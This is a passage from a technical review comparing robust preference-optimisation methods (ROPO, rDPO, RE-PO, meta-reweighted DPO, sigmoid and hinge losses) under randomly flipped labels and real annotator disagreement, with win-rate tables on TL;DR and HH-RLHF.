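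Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss is poorly suited to spotting flips. With Llama 2 7B on TL;DR, about 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss had flipped labels under DPO, compared with 60% under ROPO. But both losses fall steadily as u rises, so for any given model, ranking the pairs by either loss would give the same order and filter out the same ones. The difference must come from training. A model trained with DPO has already started to fit the flipped labels, so their loss is no longer unusually high. This is consistent with results from Mistral on TL;DR with 20% flips, where DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%.

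On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, filtering added 1.7 points to the gain from the loss, and the new pairs reduced it by 0.4 points. The change of loss contributed about twice as much as filtering at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. ROPO's largest leads are on TL;DR, where it beat DPO by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama 2 with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute such leads to noise already in the data. The new pairs may also contribute, because they teach the policy to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, and the test compares the policy's summaries with responses from that dataset.

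Other methods estimate how far to trust each label. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) revised and published as *RE-PO*, uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with those probabilities as weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model with 20% of labels flipped, Bayes' rule gives a label at u = 0 an 80% chance of being correct, and one at u = −5 a 3% chance. For the logistic loss, expectation-maximisation maximises the same likelihood that Christiano and colleagues had used, which allows for flipped labels.

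Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small second network to set the weights. It takes the difference and the sum of the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Training this network would normally require some comparisons with reliable labels. Qu and colleagues instead translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the policy's preference between the two responses stays the same. This can penalise unstable preferences, but not a consistent bias that the policy has learned, such as favouring longer responses.

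The experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained with small adapters on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with DPO's. The score in the table is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means equal to DPO. One baseline is Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu and Xie, 2025). Dr. DPO optimises against worst-case pairs and has an added setting for how reliable the pairs are.

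| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight σ(u) | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

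In the row with fixed weights, Qu and colleagues multiply each pair's logistic gradient by σ(u) and hold that weight constant during the update. The resulting gradient has size σ(u)σ(−u), the same as that of the sigmoid loss, which is one of the symmetric losses. So the sigmoid loss beat DPO at every flip rate. Learning the weights added more than 0.1 to the score in only two of six cases. Changing the confidence threshold used to train the weights moved the TL;DR score at 20% flips by 0.13, which is more than the gap to Dr. DPO there.

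On TL;DR with 20% flips, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished flipped labels from correct ones.

The squared loss did worse than the logistic loss in every column, as it had on the film reviews, but the two performed about equally well in Liang and colleagues' experiments. The squared loss needs its own τ, which should be smaller when labels are flipped at rate ε, so comparisons of IPO and DPO under noise depend heavily on how carefully each was tuned.

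### Injected flips and real disagreement

All these tests flip labels at random with the same probability for every pair. Real errors cluster on close pairs, a problem that Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge but leave to future work. Cao and colleagues list other sources of error, including inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators. A bounded loss handles random flips on easy pairs best, because the model can learn from similar pairs that the label is wrong. On a close pair, u stays near zero, where the gradients of ROPO and the sigmoid loss are largest.

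Injected flips also add to the disagreement already in the data. If a quarter of the labels contradict the majority, flipping 40% of all labels raises that share to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45%. Few real datasets are likely to be that close to random.

Sincere disagreement is a different problem from mislabelling because there is no correct label to recover. The table shows the best u when every vote is recorded correctly but people disagree.

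| Share preferring A (η) | Logistic | rDPO, ε = 20% | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid | Hinge, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.30 | infinite | 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.61 | 3.00 | infinite | 1 |
| 85% | 1.73 | infinite | 4.25 | infinite | 1 |

Each robust method treats part of the minority as error and exaggerates the majority's preference. The rDPO correction exaggerates weak majorities mildly, but removes the minority altogether once the minority is no larger than ε. The sigmoid loss exaggerates every majority without limit. The hinge loss overstates the 55% preference and understates the 85% one, both by a bounded amount. An experiment that scores only whether the policy recovers the original label cannot detect these distortions.

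Chowdhury and colleagues also ran one test on human comparisons without flipping any labels. They tried four values of ε on HH-RLHF, from 10% to 40%, and rDPO worked best at 10%. With that value and Llama 2 7B, rDPO raised the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The best ε need not match the true error rate, because the correction also makes training more aggressive. The test did not include a hinge loss, and each pair had only one recorded label.

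None of these experiments compares the hinge loss with the logistic loss on repeated human judgements of the same pairs. The nearest substitute is the test with handwritten digits, where simulated annotators disagree about close pairs. It measured only how often the larger digit scored higher, not whether the score differences reflected how much the annotators disagreed.
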